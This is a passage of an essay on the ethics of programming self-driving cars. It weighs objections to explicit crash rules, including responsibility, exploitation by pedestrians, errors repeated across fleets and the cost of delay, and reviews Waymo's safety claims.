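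Roff argues similarly, but more directly, that it would be absurd to say a car has a duty not to kill anyone, but not absurd to question the engineers who chose its objectives. The objection is therefore a good reason to change how we talk about the car, but not a reason for designers to stop examining its priorities.

### Choosing victims in advance

The most natural objection to crash algorithms is that a company that writes a rule for whom to hit has planned the harm. This seems much worse than the terrible mistake of a driver who swerves in panic and hits a pedestrian. The objection is persuasive when a rule singles out a kind of person, such as the old or the poor.

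This objection is less persuasive against a policy such as braking in a straight line, which targets nobody and may lower everyone's risk, even though the company could predict that some people would die under it. Patrick Lin, whom Roff quotes, thinks designers bear more responsibility for bad outcomes because they have time to think, but having that time is also a reason to expect better decisions from them than from a frightened driver.

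Human reflexes also distribute harm, sometimes to people outside the car. Waymo reported in *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) that one of its test drivers took control that year when another car moved abruptly towards his vehicle, which then had a collision that injured a motorcyclist. One crash cannot show that software would do better in general.

People seem to hold software to a different standard. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) reports experiments by Meder and others in which people judged staying in lane to be more moral for automated cars than for human drivers. A larger share also said that an automated car should never swerve. This supports a cautious default such as braking in lane, but that default is still a choice made in advance. Even if a company refuses to think about unavoidable crashes, its cars will behave in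 some particular way when one happens.

### Tracing responsibility

If a car that follows a moral theory kills someone, the company might blame the philosophers who recommended the theory, the regulator who approved it or the passenger who chose a setting. With so many people involved, perhaps nobody would be held responsible.

But a written priority is easier to trace than an unwritten one. If a rule says that the car may pass within a metre of a cyclist to save 30 seconds, investigators can ask who approved it and on what evidence. Charisi and colleagues note that designers can also check explicit rules before the car goes into service. If the car learned its passing distance from thousands of drivers, investigators may have no such decision to examine.

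Good records also matter. Rakow and colleagues discuss a cyclist who complains that a car frightened her. Engineers may be unable to tell what went wrong if the car recorded only its speed and distance, but they may find the cause if it also recorded the lighting and the wet road. Good records don't guarantee compensation, which depends on the law, but removing the moral theory usually makes responsibility harder to trace.

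### Exploiting a predictable car

People can take advantage of a car if they know what it will do. Suppose stepping out in front of a car would save a pedestrian 20 seconds, and she expects to live another 60 years, or about 1.9 billion seconds. If one human driver in ten million would fail to stop, stepping out would shorten her life by an average of 190 seconds, so she waits. If a self-driving car would fail to stop once in a billion times, she would lose only about two seconds on average, so she steps out. Passengers could then spend much of their journey waiting for people who had no right of way.

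People could also play more dangerous tricks. If a car always minimised deaths, two people could step into the road to make it drive its only passenger into a wall. A car that brakes in its lane and never sacrifices its passenger would be much harder to use as a weapon. The risk of exploitation therefore counts against some moral theories more than others.

A cautious car with no moral theory would be just as easy to exploit by stepping in front of it. Keeping the car's behaviour secret would not help for long, because people can learn it by watching. Making the car less reliable at stopping would discourage pedestrians from doing this, but it would not be an acceptable solution. Cities could fine people who abuse the cars, and companies could publish their general priorities without revealing exactly what triggers an evasive manoeuvre.

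### Repeating an error across a fleet

Human drivers make different moral mistakes. Some give cyclists too little room, while others wait too long. A fleet with a mistaken rule repeats the same mistake wherever it drives. In systems built on an explicit theory, designers choose the theory before the car goes into service and it stays fixed in use, as Charisi and colleagues note. They see this as an advantage because it allows a careful choice, but any mistake the designers miss would also stay fixed.

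However, any widely used software can repeat an error, including a network that has learned to pass cyclists too closely. An explicit rule is at least easier to find and correct. Evans and colleagues say designers should keep reviewing and updating their moral profiles as laws and public attitudes change. Henschke and Arora recommend assessing the whole system of vehicles as well as each car, according to the University of Twente's *UT philosophers Adam Henschke and Chirag Arora publish new article*. A rule that looks harmless in one car may still put too much risk on one group when a fleet follows it.

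The objection is a strong reason not to make any answer permanent. It is also a reason to try a new rule in one district first, where a mistake would affect fewer people.

### Lives lost to delay

In *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, Bhargava and Berkey (2016) argue that under certain plausible conditions, driving an ordinary car would become like driving drunk, because a much safer alternative would exist. They think a ban on making and selling new ordinary cars would then be justified. If they are right, holding back safe cars to settle philosophical questions could lead to many deaths.

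Suppose a country has 40,000 road deaths a year, and driverless cars could take over 5% of its driving and prevent 80% of the deaths on those trips. They would save 1,600 lives a year, so a six-month delay would mean 800 more deaths. Suppose the delay produced a better rule for unavoidable crashes, which prevented 1% of the 400 deaths that remained on those trips each year. The rule would save four lives a year, so if driverless cars stayed at 5% of driving, it would take 200 years to make up for the delay.

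This is a strong argument against waiting for a complete theory. But companies can settle their priorities while they develop the car, so this need not cause any delay. The calculation also depends on the company knowing that its cars would prevent 80% of deaths, which is hard to establish before they have driven a very long way. The objection also depends on a view about value, namely that the number of lives saved is decisive.

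### Designs that stop short of a full theory

Designers can respond to these objections without either coding a complete theory or ignoring the subject.

Developers could disclose their cars' priorities. The two Carnegie Mellon philosophers in Issues in Science and Technology want a public debate about which values cars should embody and what developers should have to tell people about them. They also think developers seeking approval should explain how their tests relate to the conditions in which the cars will drive. A company might publish the smallest gap it allows when its cars pass a cyclist and how long they will wait rather than pass more closely. It should also publish test results, since a learned system may not drive as its designers intended. Cyclists could then object to the numbers before anyone got hurt, although disclosure alone would not make the numbers fair.

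Designers can also limit themselves to constraints. In one approach Evans and colleagues describe, a car facing an unavoidable crash must still obey the traffic code and not endanger uninvolved people, such as by driving onto the pavement. People with different moral theories can often agree on prohibitions like these. But if the only rule about cyclists is to leave at least a metre, the weights in the planner still determine whether the car leaves 1.1 metres or two.

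Rakow and colleagues propose a third design, which identifies conflicts between values and records them for review. Engineers start with cautious assumptions about what people value, simulate traffic to find situations where those values conflict, and show these situations to the people affected. The engineers then revise the assumptions and repeat the process. If cars frighten cyclists by passing too closely, the engineers might improve the car's ability to detect discomfort, forbid close passes or put less weight on saving time.

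The design also limits which conflicts the car may resolve by itself. In one example, a car on a motorway may trade off emissions, travel time and smooth traffic flow, but the driver has limited extra travel time to 20%. If the car is at least 85% confident that it will exceed the limit, it asks the driver what to do. For any handover, the car has to work out the last moment at which an answer would still be useful and prepare a fallback in case none comes. It stores new and unresolved conflicts in a database, which can help the authorities improve the rules they write.

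This suits everyday driving choices better than emergencies, when the car would have no time to ask anyone. AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025), an account of the same work, describes a dog running into the road. The car can swerve towards an oncoming car that might make space, hit a roadside barrier or hit the dog. Either of the first two options could injure people, but the article says they risk only material damage, which makes the choice look easy.

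The proposal is a framework that has not yet been tested in a car. Rakow and colleagues leave open how to tell when a car has failed morally. They suggest that one could approximate a value with a target, such as putting the environment ahead of efficiency for more than half the distance travelled. A car could meet that target and still ignore the environment wherever it mattered most. Even so, a record of conflicts would help people correct the car's priorities, which is needed to answer the objections about rigid rules and repeated errors.

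### What Waymo says about its choices

Waymo mostly describes its priorities in terms of safety. *Our Approach to Safety* states that the company's software is always alert and follows speed limits, and the document supports Vision Zero, the effort to eliminate traffic deaths and serious injuries. Slides by Trent Victor list regulatory compliance, conflict avoidance and collision avoidance among Waymo's criteria. They also describe a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the danger, a more demanding standard than the average human driver.

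Waymo acknowledges that some risk remains after its precautions. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Discusses How It Knows When Robotaxis Are Safe To Deploy* (2025) quotes the company as saying that no single metric can establish safety, and that it uses several methods to analyse this residual risk. Deciding how much of it is acceptable requires a value judgement. So does deciding how long a car should wait behind a cyclist. A goal of zero deaths doesn't settle how long to wait, because the car could always reduce the risk a little further by waiting longer.

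Streetsblog USA's *The False ‘Trolley Problem’ At the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) criticises Waymo for saying it has a "plan" for when one of its cars kills someone, and argues that we should plan for a world in which no car kills anyone. A company can do both, but the public can't tell from a plan for responding to a death how much danger the company accepted beforehand.

Calling a crash "unavoidable" can hide the same question. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman criticises Waymo and Zoox, another driverless taxi company, for presenting crashes as physically unavoidable. One of his examples is the Waymo car that hit a child near a school in January 2026. He argues that we must also ask how a careful driver would have responded to the surrounding risk. A car that brakes as hard as it can once a child appears may still have been going too fast for a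 street full of children.

### Answers to the eight objections

| Objection | Answer | Effect of leaving the theory out |
|---|---|---|
| No theory commands agreement | Look for shared principles or a fair procedure, and check designs against several theories | Hides the disagreement |
| Rules cannot capture moral judgement | Use rules for limited purposes and keep reviewing them | Leaves the judgement to whoever chose the data and weights |
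| A machine is not a moral agent | Hold people responsible for its settings | Changes nothing about who faces the risk |
| Choosing victims in advance is worse than reacting | Avoid rules that target kinds of people, and prefer policies that lower everyone's risk | Avoids deliberate targeting, but the car still behaves in a predictable way |
| Responsibility becomes untraceable | Record who approved each priority and why | Usually makes tracing harder |
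| People can exploit known priorities | Choose rules that are hard to abuse, and penalise abuse | Prevents some tricks, but people can still exploit a cautious car |
| A fixed theory repeats its errors across a fleet | Introduce rules gradually and revise them | Removes errors specific to the theory, but other shared errors remain |
| Delay costs lives | Settle priorities during development, without waiting for a complete theory | May save time, but still requires a judgement about acceptable risk |
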